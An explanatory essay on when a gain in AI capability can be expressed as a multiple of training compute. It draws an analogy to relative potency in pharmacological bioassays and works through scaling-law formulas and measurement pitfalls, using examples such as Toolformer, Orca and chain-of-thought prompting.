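# When can a gain in AI capability be expressed as a multiple of training compute?

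## What it means to express a capability gain as extra training compute

A compute multiplier expresses an improvement in AI technique as extra training compute. When forecasters say that a technique is "worth 5x", they mean that a developer not using it would need five times as much training compute to produce an equally good model. Such figures appear in forecasts of AI progress, company announcements and safety policies. Pharmacologists use an older measure of the same form, relative potency, which gives the strength of one drug preparation as a multiple of another's.

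Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and it answers 60% of the questions on a test correctly. The developer then trains a second model with the same number of operations and a new technique, and it scores 67%. To express this gain as training compute, the developer trains more models with the old method, increasing the number of operations until one scores 67%. If this takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the technique raised the score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and the gain is written as 5x.

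Let P₀(C) be the performance that the reference method, the old way of building models, reaches with an amount of computation C, and let P₁(C) be the performance of the new method, which includes the technique. If the new method uses C₁, the reference method matches it at the amount C₀ for which P₀(C₀) = P₁(C₁). The compute multiplier is C₀ / C₁. Many AI researchers call this the compute-equivalent gain, a name from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023).

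### Compute, performance and the curve between them

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training changes step by step. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates six operations per parameter for each token of training text, where a token is a short word or a piece of one. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so by this rule its training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

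Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. In post-training, developers refine the model with methods such as reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. Training compute usually means the compute used in both stages combined. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99% of that total when the EU drafted its AI Act, and developers have since relied much more on post-training.

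The sum also leaves out some compute. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and most official counts cover only the student's training. Epoch AI gives an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's compute. Ignoring the teacher would make distillation look like a compute saving of more than thirtyfold, but nobody could have trained the student this way without training the teacher first.

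Of the several measures of performance, the closest to the training process is pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting text that developers have held out of the training data. To calculate it, one takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages over all tokens and reverses the sign. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39, and raising that probability to one half would lower the loss to about 0.69. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale (4 and 2 in these two cases).

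Loss describes the model before post-training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, and calls it an excellent research tool because it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, was responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which published loss figures from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI and argued that developers should adopt perplexity as a shared measure.

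People who use AI models care more about what the models can do, which researchers measure with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The 60% and 67% in the toy case are benchmark scores.

A scaling curve plots either measure against training compute for a single method. The compute axis is logarithmic, so steps of equal length multiply compute by the same factor. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from Magic, a company that develops coding models, contains a recent example. Magic trained four models with one recipe, each on roughly ten times the compute of the one before, from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP. It then measured their loss on a private collection of computer code in bits per byte, which allows comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The loss fell with each tenfold increase in compute, from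 0.246 to 0.222, 0.202 and then 0.194, and the last drop was the smallest.

On such a plot, the new technique in the toy case appears as a vertical gap of seven points at the same compute. The multiplier is the horizontal gap, or how far one must move along the reference curve to gain the same seven points.

### Why forecasters want a common unit

Differences in score on different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-high, which was probably GPT-4o with additional reasoning training and more time to think. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, which consists of mathematics problems. The same change in the model therefore added 29 points on one benchmark and 45 on the other. The gains also differ when measured by the share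 of mistakes removed, which was a little over half on GPQA Diamond and nine tenths on MATH.

Changes in loss are similarly hard to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a trend to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out text from the company's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. The second rate is about seven times the first, but hardly anyone could tell from 0.156 alone how much more capable the newer models are.

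Davidson and colleagues wanted to compare post-training enhancements, which are ways of getting more out of a finished model, such as letting it use a web browser or prompting it to reason step by step. Each technique came with results on its own benchmarks, and it was unclear how 10% greater accuracy in mathematics compared with 10% greater accuracy on a test of general knowledge, or with 10% lower perplexity. They chose training compute as the common measure because research on scaling had found a strong relationship between the compute used to train models and their general capabilities.

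Hilton and co-workers had already defined a model's "intrinsic performance" as the least training compute needed to reach the same result. A compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of two such amounts.

In the toy case, the reference score rises by seven points for a fivefold increase in compute, or ten points for every tenfold increase. The same seven points would be equal to only about 2.2x compute on a benchmark where the reference score climbs twice as fast, and 25x where it climbs half as fast. Dividing the gain by the slope of the reference curve removes differences in how the benchmarks score, but it also makes the result depend heavily on that slope. If the curve is flat, a small gain becomes a very large multiplier.

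The practice has spread well beyond post-training. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published recipes and public text datasets from 2019 to 2025. They couldn't compare the models by loss because the training text varied, so they used a combined score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was equivalent to 12.0x more training compute, and better models to 3.7x. Both figures are for a single budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than GPT-3 took.

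Effective compute is a model's actual training compute times its compute multiplier, so the toy model with the new technique has an actual compute of 10²⁴ FLOP and an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This figure is meaningful only relative to a stated reference method. Forecasters multiply growth rates in the same way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how AI could speed up technological change, multiplied the yearly growth in physical compute at the time, about 4.5x, by a yearly gain of about 3x from better training algorithms to get growth in effective compute of more than 10x a year. It then multiplied this by a further 3x for post-training to get more than 30x.

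Safety policies have also used this quantity. Anthropic made a fourfold rise in effective compute a threshold in its policy, and in 2024 the company said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached it. In both uses, people measure a multiplier in one setting and rely on it in another, usually for larger models and tasks outside the original test.

### Relative potency in pharmacology

Pharmacologists have to solve the same problem before they can release a vaccine or a hormone. For many such products, chemical analysis can't establish the strength of a batch, so laboratories use a bioassay, in which they give the product to living material, often cells in the small wells of a plastic plate, and measure the response at several doses. *Assessing Nonparallelism in Bioassays* (Gaines Das and Robinson, 2008) shows two plates on which every well received the same treatment, yet the responses differ from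 well to well and from plate to plate. Responses can vary with the age of the cells and how quickly someone adds the reagents.

An absolute measurement of strength would therefore change from day to day. Laboratories avoid this by testing a reference preparation alongside the new batch, because any disturbance should affect two very similar preparations equally. They report relative potency, which is the dose of the reference divided by the dose of the new batch that has the same effect. If 10 mg of the reference has the same effect as 2 mg of the new batch, the relative potency is 5.

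The two vocabularies match term by term:

| Bioassay | AI training |
|---|---|
| Dose | Training compute |
| Response | Performance (a benchmark score or pretraining loss) |
| Reference preparation | Reference method |
| Test preparation | New method |
| Dose-response curve | Scaling curve |
| Relative potency | Compute multiplier |

Pharmacology adds a condition. Gaines Das and Robinson write that one preparation must behave as though it were a dilution of the other in something completely inert. The two dose-response curves then have the same shape and are a constant horizontal distance apart on a logarithmic dose axis. If the condition fails, the relative potency changes with the dose at which one measures it.

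Two imaginary painkillers illustrate this. Pharmacologists often describe a drug by a Hill curve, in which a dose d produces 1 / (1 + (h/d)ⁿ) of the maximum effect. The dose that produces half the maximum effect is h, and the Hill coefficient, n, sets how steeply the effect rises. The standard drug has h = 10 mg and n = 1, and the new drug has h = 2 mg and n = 2. Both have the same maximum effect.

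| Effect (share of maximum) | Standard drug | New drug | Ratio of doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 mg | 1 mg | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10 mg | 2 mg | 5 |
| 80% | 40 mg | 4 mg | 10 |
| 90% | 90 mg | 6 mg | 15 |

A laboratory that compared the drugs only at half the maximum effect would call the new one five times as strong, which is correct at that level. But a doctor who used that figure to replace 40 mg of the standard drug would give 8 mg of the new one, twice what the patient needs. Replacing 2.5 mg with 0.5 mg would reduce the effect from 20% to about 6%. Below an effect of roughly 4%, the new drug is the weaker of the two. If both drugs had the same Hill coefficient, the ratio would be 5 in every row.

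Drugs can also differ in their maximum effect, and no dose of the weaker drug can produce an effect above its own maximum, even if the stronger drug can. *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy* (Sinzger, Vanhoefer and colleagues, 2019) shows that for Hill curves, the ratio of equally effective doses is constant exactly when the drugs have the same maximum effect and the same Hill coefficient, which it calls a "central but rare case". Bioassays avoid this problem by comparing preparations of what should be the same substance. A new AI technique may resemble a purer batch of the old method, or it may be more like a different drug, and a reader told only that it is "worth 5x" can't tell which.

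As with the painkillers, the multiplier in the toy case can change with the amount of compute. Suppose the new method gains 14 points for every tenfold increase in compute, while the reference method gains 10. At 10²⁴ FLOP the scores are still 67% and 60%, so the new method is still worth 5x. At 10²³ they are 53% and 50%, so it is worth 2x, and at 10²⁵ they are 81% and 70%, so it is worth more than 12x.

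The multiple can also change with the test. Magic reports that its recipe needs less compute than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, to reach the same loss: 48 times less on computer code, 45 times less on research papers, and 127 times less on worked mathematics problems. Davidson and colleagues cautioned from the start that a technique worth 5x on one benchmark may not be as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with nearly everything and learning to use a calculator does not. What must be true of two methods for "worth 5x" to mean the same thing at another training scale, on another test, or for another kind of task?

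## The conditions for a single multiplier

A multiplier of 5x measured at one training scale also holds at another if the two methods' scaling curves are parallel. It also holds on another test if models rank in the same order on both tests, regardless of which method produced them. A pair of methods can meet either condition without the other, so each condition needs its own evidence.

### Why parallel curves give one number

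The proof assumes that performance rises strictly with compute under both methods, so that each level of performance corresponds to a single amount of compute. It covers only the levels that both methods can reach. (Loss falls as models improve, so for loss one reverses the sign.)

Suppose the multiplier has the same value, m, at every level of performance. A model trained with the new method and compute C then performs as well as a reference model trained with compute mC, so P₁(C) = P₀(mC) for every C. Because log(mC) = log C + log m, the new curve on a logarithmic compute axis is the reference curve shifted left by log m.

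Suppose instead that the new curve is the reference curve shifted left by a fixed distance s, measured in powers of ten. Then P₁(C) = P₀(10ˢ·C) for every C. Because the reference method's performance strictly increases with compute, it needs exactly 10ˢ times the compute to match the new method. The multiplier is therefore 10ˢ at every level. A multiplier of 5 corresponds to a shift of about 0.7.

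Sinzger and colleagues state the condition as two curves being identical up to a rescaling of the dose axis, which here is compute. The curves can be straight, S-shaped or any other shape that keeps rising, but the horizontal gap between them, measured as a multiple of compute, must stay constant. A constant reduction in loss can be worth different multiples at different scales. The loss of Magic's models fell by 0.024 over the first tenfold increase in compute and by only 0.008 over the last. A technique that lowered the loss by 0.008 at every scale would therefore be worth about 2.2x compute at the small end, where that is a third of the gain from a tenfold increase, and 10x at the large end, where it is the whole gain.

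Parallel curves also allow multipliers to be combined and the reference method to be changed. If method B has a multiplier of 5x over method A, and method C has a multiplier of 2x over B, then C has a multiplier of 10x over A. Using B as the reference instead of A divides every model's effective compute by five, so the ratios between models stay the same. If the curves are not parallel, the 5x and 2x can be multiplied only if both refer to the same level of performance.

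### Dilutions and different drugs

Two curves have no general reason to be parallel. In bioassay, parallel curves are expected only when the test sample is a dilution of the standard.

AI training has a few cases like this. Suppose a developer's old software fills four fifths of every batch of training text with blank tokens, which use computation but don't help the model learn. New software leaves the blanks out. With C operations, it trains the same model that the old software would have trained with 5C. The multiplier is therefore 5 at every scale and on every test, and it can be established without a benchmark.

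The statistician David Finney called the pharmacological version an analytical dilution assay. Only one ingredient in the sample has any effect, so measuring potency means measuring how much of that ingredient the sample contains, and any animal or cell culture should give the same answer. In a comparative assay, the two preparations contain different substances. Researchers can still find doses with equal effects, but the ratio of those doses may depend on the animal as well as the drugs.

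In 1949 Jerne and Wood distinguished two kinds of validity for such experiments. Fundamental validity means that the test preparation acts as a dilution of the standard. Statistical validity means that the measured responses fit the model behind the calculation, for instance that the two lines are parallel. Failing the statistical check indicates a problem, but passing it does not establish fundamental validity. The US Pharmacopeia's chapter *1032 Design and Development of Biological Assays* treats statistical similarity as a consequence of biological similarity, but statistical similarity can also have other causes.

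In *Biological Assays with Special Reference to Biological Standards*, an address from the same year, Irwin gives the example of a laboratory that wants to know how much vitamin A a cod-liver oil contains. It feeds the oil to some rats and a vitamin A standard to others, and measures their growth. For both groups, growth rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the dose, and the two lines are parallel. This suggests that the rats use a constant proportion of the vitamin in the oil. It does not prove that they use all of it, and another species might use a different proportion.

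The measured potency of vitamin D can depend on the test animal. The vitamin comes in two forms, D2 and D3, and amounts that are equivalent for rats are far from equivalent for chicks, which can use D3 but not D2. A laboratory that compares a mixture of the two with pure D2 will therefore get different potencies from rats and chicks. Irwin pointed out that the definition of potency allows it to vary with the kind of effect or its intensity. When it does vary, the definition is much less useful in practice.

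According to *A Bayesian Approach to Parallel Line Bioassay* (Darby, 1976), the two preparations in an assay usually have similar but not identical active ingredients, so their curves are only approximately shifted copies of each other. Analysts use the middle part of the curves, where both are close to straight.

Most AI techniques, such as a new network design, a better collection of training text or a round of reinforcement learning, change what the model learns as well as how much compute it needs to learn it. Multipliers for such techniques can have statistical validity at most, because they rest on comparisons between particular training runs. If two curves are parallel between 10²¹ and 10²³ FLOP, no known mechanism ensures that they stay parallel at 10²⁶. The blank-token case differs because the developer knows why the saving occurs.

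### The multiplier from scaling laws

Researchers usually describe the fall in pretraining loss with a power law:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

Here E is the irreducible loss, the level the curve never falls below, however much compute is used. The scaling exponent, a, sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows, and A sets the overall size of that remaining loss. Each method has its own three constants. Setting the two losses equal and solving for C₀ gives the multiplier in every case.

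If the methods share E and a, the condition is A₀·C₀^(−a) = A₁·C₁^(−a), and so

C₀/C₁ = (A₀/A₁)^(1/a)

The right side has no compute term, so the multiplier is constant and the curves are parallel. Language models have small exponents, often around 0.1, so 1/a is large. With a = 0.09, a method whose reducible loss is 10% larger at every scale needs about 2.9 times the compute to reach the same loss.

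If they share E but have different exponents, the same steps give

C₀/C₁ = (A₀/A₁)^(1/a₀) · C₁^(a₁/a₀ − 1)

If the old and new methods have different scaling exponents, the multiplier depends on the amount of training compute. It grows with compute if the new method has the larger exponent and shrinks otherwise.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted curves of this form to small language models of two designs. The LSTM reads text one token at a time and was common before 2017, and the Transformer is the basis of nearly all current language models. The researchers took 1.9 as the irreducible loss for both, and found exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much training compute as the Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the irreducible level, and 29 times as much to reach a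 loss 2.5 above it.

This growth follows from the formula. Since 0.093/0.067 − 1 is about 0.39, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute raises the multiplier by a factor of 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The factor is only about 1.9 for every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute, because the LSTM's compute must grow more than tenfold to match a tenfold increase in the Transformer's. Gundlach and colleagues define their multiplier as a function of the reference method's compute. Other authors may use the new method's compute, or the level of performance, as Cornfield did when he derived a potency function for drugs with unequal slopes. A claim that a multiplier "doubles with every tenfold increase in scale" is therefore incomplete unless its author specifies which of these measures "scale" refers to.

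Power laws with different exponents also cross at some amount of compute. With the published constants, the LSTM and Transformer curves cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, below which the LSTM would be the better method. That is about a thousand times less compute than the smallest runs in the fit, so the crossing point is not a reliable measurement. But a crossing can fall within the range of compute that matters, and then a technique that saves compute at one scale wastes it at another.

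One pair in the same experiments is close to parallel. When the researchers reversed four later refinements in their modern Transformer, including how it encodes each token's position, the exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. That gap changes the multiplier by roughly a tenth for every tenfold increase in compute. The researchers treat these refinements as independent of scale, which is reasonable over the range they tested. Over six further powers of ten, the drift would add up to a factor of almost two, and whether the assumption is still reasonable depends on how much error the user of the figure can accept.

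Unequal irreducible losses cause worse trouble. The general formula is

C₀/C₁ = (A₀/(L − E₀))^(1/a₀) ÷ (A₁/(L − E₁))^(1/a₁)

As L falls towards E₀, the reference method's compute grows without limit. Suppose two methods have the same A and an exponent of 0.1, but the reference method levels off at 1.9 and the new one at 1.8:

| Loss to reach | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 2.4 | 6.2 |
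| 2.1 | 58 |
| 2.0 | 1,024 |
| 1.85 | infinite: only the new method gets there |
| 1.75 | undefined: neither method gets there |

If the two levels were swapped, the multiplier would fall to zero at losses that only the reference method could reach. Gundlach and colleagues note that when a method's performance plateaus, the multiplier may be undefined at some levels of performance. Informally, the method would need "infinite" compute to reach them.

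Two methods can have different irreducible losses if one of them has limits of its own. A model that reads only the previous word, for example, can't use anything earlier in the sentence, so its loss levels off above the floor set by the text, however much compute it gets. Without such limits, E in theory measures how unpredictable the text itself is, so it is the same for every method tested on that text. Gundlach and colleagues follow this reasoning, and when they fitted E separately for each of their designs, it came out near 1.9 every time. However, their comparison stops at a loss 2.5 above that level, where a small difference in E would be very hard to see.

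Measuring each method's progress towards its own limit can make the multiplier constant, but the multiplier then no longer compares equally good models. In the table's example, the two methods have the same A and a, so the multiplier is always exactly 1 and the new method's whole advantage disappears. Toxicologists do something similar when they divide one chemical's half-maximum dose by another's although the maxima differ.

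### Changing the scale of the score

Some critics of AI progress charts argue that there is no good y-axis for them, because AI capability has no scale with meaningful intervals. A rise from 40% to 50% on a benchmark need not be as large an improvement as a rise from 80% to 90%. Statisticians can combine many benchmarks into a capability index, with one score per model, but the intervals on the index then come from the curve they chose for converting benchmark scores into ability. Recent progress looks roughly linear on a capability index but exponential on the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Plotting the logarithm of the time horizon makes that trend look roughly linear too, and the critics see no fact that makes either axis the right one. If they are correct, there is no definite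 answer to whether AI progress is speeding up.

Much of this criticism does not apply to a compute multiplier. Let h be any strictly increasing function, and replace every score P by h(P) for both methods. Then h(P₀(C₀)) = h(P₁(C₁)) exactly when P₀(C₀) = P₁(C₁), so the multiplier at each value of C₁ is unchanged, and curves that were parallel remain parallel. The multiplier is therefore the same whether performance is measured as loss or perplexity, percentages or odds, or a time horizon or its logarithm. Such conversions change vertical gaps, growth rates and the bends in a trend, but the multiplier depends only on which models are equally good. It is measured on the compute axis, where zero means no compute and every operation counts the same.

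A multiplier doesn't measure how much better a model has become. Two successive gains of 5x are equal in compute, but the second may make far more difference to users than the first. One could define equal ratios of effective compute as equal steps in capability, but that would be a convention that depends on the reference method.

The argument also starts from a score that somebody has already chosen. Perplexity is just a rescaling of loss, but no rescaling turns a coding score into a history score. Averages raise the same problem less obviously. If one model scores 50% and 90% on two benchmarks and another scores 65% and 76%, the second has the higher average, by 70.5% to 70%. But if each score is converted to log-odds (the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones) before averaging, the first model is ahead by 1.10 to 0.89. Rescaling a finished average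 changes neither the order of the models nor the multiplier, but rescaling the scores that go into it can change both. Patel and Han's figures for data and models depend on this choice of scale because they use a combined score from ten benchmarks.

The function h must also be the same for both methods. If the new method's training text contains the benchmark's questions, a score of 67% indicates less ability under the new method than under the old one. The scores then give a stable multiplier, but for something other than what the forecaster wanted to measure.

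Finally, h must be strictly increasing, but real scores flatten at both ends. On a multiple-choice test with four options, models too weak to do better than guessing all score about 25%. Any weak reference model then matches any weak new one, so the compute ratio could be anything. The same happens at the top, where a model that answers everything correctly matches every stronger model. Transforming the scores cannot recover differences that the test did not record. Converting scores to pass or fail is an extreme case of this flattening, since it leaves only one point at which to compare the methods, which is not enough to show whether their curves are parallel.

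### When benchmarks agree

So far the argument has used one score at a time. For a multiplier to hold across benchmarks, something else must be true.

Suppose a model's scores on all benchmarks depend only on a single number θ, the shared index. This index depends on the training compute C and the method, and is written θ(C, 0) for the reference method and θ(C, 1) for the new one. The score on benchmark k is g_k(θ), where g_k can be any strictly increasing function and can differ between benchmarks.

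On benchmark k, the reference method matches a new model with compute C₁ at the C₀ for which g_k(θ(C₀, 0)) = g_k(θ(C₁, 1)). Because g_k is strictly increasing, this holds exactly when θ(C₀, 0) = θ(C₁, 1). This second equation does not depend on k, so C₀ and the multiplier are the same for every benchmark. The multiplier can still vary with C₁, so a shared index does not guarantee parallel curves.

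Conversely, if the multiplier between two methods is the same on every benchmark at each value of C₁, effective compute can serve as the index. A new model with an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP gets the same score on every benchmark as a reference model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Multipliers that differ between benchmarks by more than noise therefore refute the shared index for that pair of methods. For example, Magic's 48x on computer code and 127x on worked mathematics problems can't both be right if one index governs both losses. The comparison must use the same new model on both tests. If the coding figure came from a run of 10²² FLOP and the mathematics figure from one of 10²⁴, curves that aren't parallel could explain the difference even if one index governs both losses.

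This condition is weaker than the one the critics dispute. A typical capability index assumes that ability converts to score along the same S-shaped curve on every benchmark, apart from the curve's position and steepness, and uses that curve to measure the gaps between models' abilities. Without this assumption, benchmark scores determine only the order of those abilities. That order is enough for a multiplier, but not for a chart of progress over time, which also needs the size of the gaps.

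If benchmarks share an index, checking for parallel curves on one of them is enough, because the multiplier function is the same on all of them. Without a shared index, the check has to be repeated for each benchmark, and the constants can differ even if every pair of curves is parallel. Darby imagines a laboratory that is about to test a vitamin D preparation on chickens and bases its expectations for the potency on a comparison with the standard made only in rats. That is sensible if both preparations contain the same form of the vitamin. If one contains D2 and the other D3, Irwin's example shows how wrong those expectations could be, and parallel lines in rats would not rule this out. A forecaster who measures a multiplier on pretraining loss and applies it to office work is also assuming that the result carries over.

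The table gives the strongest claim each combination allows, within the tested range of compute and set of benchmarks. "Parallel" here means parallel on every benchmark in the set.

| | Shared index | No shared index |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel curves | "Worth 5x." One number holds for all the scales and benchmarks. | "Worth 5x on coding and 2x on mathematics." Each benchmark has its own number, which holds at all the scales. Any overall figure depends on how one weights the benchmarks. |
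| Curves not parallel | "Worth 2x at 10²³ FLOP and 5x at 10²⁴." One multiplier function holds for all the benchmarks. | "Worth 5x on this coding benchmark at 10²⁴ FLOP." The figure describes only the comparison that produced it. |

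## Setting up the comparison

Before running anything, an experimenter has to choose a reference method, decide which operations count as training compute, and pick the score that the reference and the new method must both reach. Any of these choices can change the multiplier several-fold, and so can tuning one method more carefully than the other.

Davidson and colleagues use the same four steps as in the toy case: measure the score at compute C without the enhancement, measure it at C with the enhancement, estimate the compute C′ at which the reference method would match the second score, and divide C′ by C. The first score does not enter the ratio, but it is a useful check on the reference curve, which should pass through it at C. Estimating C′ takes the most work because it requires the reference curve near the second score.

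### The reference method

The experimenter has to define "without the enhancement" by naming a model family (an architecture, a body of training text and a training recipe) that they can train at any size. An old family allows comparisons over many years, while one built to current practice shows how much compute the technique would save a developer today. The two can give very different numbers. Davidson and colleagues attribute a gain equivalent to more than 22x the training compute to a technique in which a model writes programming exercises, checks its solutions and trains on the correct ones. Their baseline was a model with no extra training in programming, and they expected a smaller gain over a more competitive one.

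The reference models should also be compute-optimal. A developer can use a given amount of compute to train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more text, and one ratio of text to model size gives the best result. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study put this ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. If the large reference models are further from the best ratio than the small ones, the reference curve rises too slowly and the multiplier comes out too high.

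This probably happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. Davidson and colleagues first estimated its value from Google's PaLM models. On two mathematics benchmarks, the prompt raised the 62-billion-parameter model's score by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did, so they put the gain at about 9x. But Google had trained both models on 780 billion tokens, only 1.4 tokens per parameter for the larger one. With a second family that they expected to be less undertrained, they estimated gains of 1.2x to 2x on seven of eight datasets. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, which made the estimate meaningless. The second set of tasks was also less mathematical, so undertraining explains only part of the drop in the estimates.

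### The lower-bound shortcut

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and published papers rarely contain a full reference curve, so they looked for cases where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger model without it. If the reference method's performance rises with compute, matching the small model with that method would take more compute than the larger model used. The larger model's training compute divided by the small model's is then a lower bound on the multiplier.

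Where a benchmark offered several such pairs, they normally kept the one with the highest ratio. This is correct if the scores are exact, since every pair then gives a valid lower bound and the highest is the most informative. But if the scores are noisy, it favours pairs in which the larger model happened to score badly.

The bound also fails if the larger model does not lie on the reference curve. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a calendar. They compared the result with two larger models, OPT-66B and the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, with Davidson and colleagues' estimates of training compute.

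| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Maths problems (ASDiv) | Missing facts (SQuAD) | Date questions (Dateset) | Open questions (Natural Questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 1.5 × 10²² | 7.5 | 17.8 | 3.9 | 12.8 |
| Toolformer, tools off | 1.5 × 10²² | 14.8 | 22.1 | 5.9 | 12.6 |
| Toolformer, tools on | 1.5 × 10²² | 40.4 | 33.8 | 27.3 | 17.7 |
| OPT-66B | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6.0 | 21.6 | 1.3 | 11.4 |
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 14.0 | 26.8 | 0.8 | 22.6 |

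Toolformer beat GPT-3 on mathematics, facts and dates, so Davidson and colleagues gave it a training-compute multiplier above 20 for those tasks. On open questions it beat OPT-66B but not GPT-3, so they gave it a multiplier above 7.

Applying the same rule to plain GPT-J, which has no enhancement, should give a multiplier of 1. But GPT-J beat OPT-66B on ASDiv and Natural Questions, so the rule gives it a multiplier of more than 7 on those benchmarks. On the date questions GPT-J beat even GPT-3, which gives it a multiplier of more than 20. The three plain models come from different developers, who used different training text and recipes, and their scores do not consistently rise with training compute.

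The figure also reflects more than the use of tools. With its tools switched off, Toolformer still scored 14.8 on ASDiv against GPT-3's 14.0, which the shortcut would already count as "more than 20x". Schick and colleagues suspect that training on many worked examples of tool calls improved the model's own arithmetic, though GPT-3 stayed ahead of the version without tools on their other two mathematics benchmarks. On the questions about missing facts, Toolformer passed 98% to its question-answering system, which is itself a language model whose training is not included in the 1.5 × 10²² FLOP.

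GPT-3 also used its compute inefficiently, training on 1.7 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 60 for GPT-J. According to the Chinchilla scaling law, as Gundlach and colleagues restate it, a compute-optimal model would reach GPT-3's predicted loss with about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of what OpenAI used. GPT-J's split between parameters and tokens was already close to optimal. Correcting for GPT-3's inefficiency alone lowers the bound from 20x to roughly 7x, but this estimate is imprecise because DeepMind fitted the law to different text.

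The calculator helped, since switching the tools on raised the same model's ASDiv score from 14.8 to 40.4. Converting that rise into compute would require a comparison with larger models from GPT-J's family. Even that comparison would fail for some of the date questions, because a model can't learn the current date from any amount of pretraining. Davidson and colleagues list Toolformer as one of two estimates, out of 13, that compare different model families, and they have little confidence in any single estimate.

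### What counts as training compute

The narrowest count of training compute covers only the run that produces the finished model and any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning rarely changes the total much, since it typically took less than 1% of pretraining compute for the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

Computation by other models can matter far more. Distillation requires running the teacher to produce the outputs that the student imitates, which Epoch AI lists separately from the teacher's training. Developers also use one model to write training text for another. For Microsoft's phi-4, writing this synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU's AI Act counts such computation, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI did not, and neither do Epoch AI's estimates. If the multiplier is 5 without this computation, adding a quarter to the new method's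 compute lowers it to 4.

Counting the teacher's training compute can reverse the conclusion when the teacher is very large. Orca's developers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues credited this technique with a compute multiplier of about 10, because Orca roughly matched ChatGPT with about a tenth of the estimated training compute. But GPT-4's training took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 200 times as much as Orca's. If all of that counts towards Orca, the multiplier falls to about 0.04. The higher figure suits a developer who can already query GPT-4, and the lower one a developer who would have to train the teacher first. The higher figure may mislead forecasts of the most advanced models, because the technique needs a teacher stronger than the student.

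Failed runs and tuning experiments also use compute. If half of a new method's runs fail, each usable model takes twice as much compute as its own training run. A forecaster estimating the total compute a developer needs should include these runs and experiments, while one comparing finished models can leave them out. In either case, the same rule must apply to both methods.

The multiplier also depends on the unit used to measure training. A multiplier in FLOP doesn't count improvements that let chips finish the same operations sooner. Researchers who compare optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters, often count training tokens instead. A newer type of optimizer can need up to about 10% more computation per step than the standard one, so a 1.1x saving in tokens could disappear when measured in FLOP. Run-time compute is a separate input, and the comparison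 should hold it fixed.

### Choosing the score

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If two models predict a passage equally well but one splits it into 10% more tokens, that model's total error is spread over more tokens, so its loss is 2.73 when the other's is 3.0. On a reference curve with an irreducible loss of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.093, as for Gundlach and colleagues' modern Transformer, a real improvement from 3.0 to 2.73 would take about 21 times the compute.

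This has become a practical problem for policy. Pachocki's essay also suggested that developers agree on common limits for new models, based partly on perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would look closer to the limit unless it was adjusted for this. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was not hard. Magic's measure, bits per byte, adjusts for the difference by dividing by the length of the text.

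The result also depends on the choice of test text. When Schick and colleagues trained GPT-J further on ordinary web pages, its perplexity on similar pages improved from 10.6 to 10.5, but on Wikipedia articles it worsened from 9.9 to 10.3. Held-out loss works best for comparing architectures or optimizers, where both methods can use the same training text, tokenizer and test text. It works poorly when the improvement is a better collection of training text, because the result then depends on which collection the test text resembles more.

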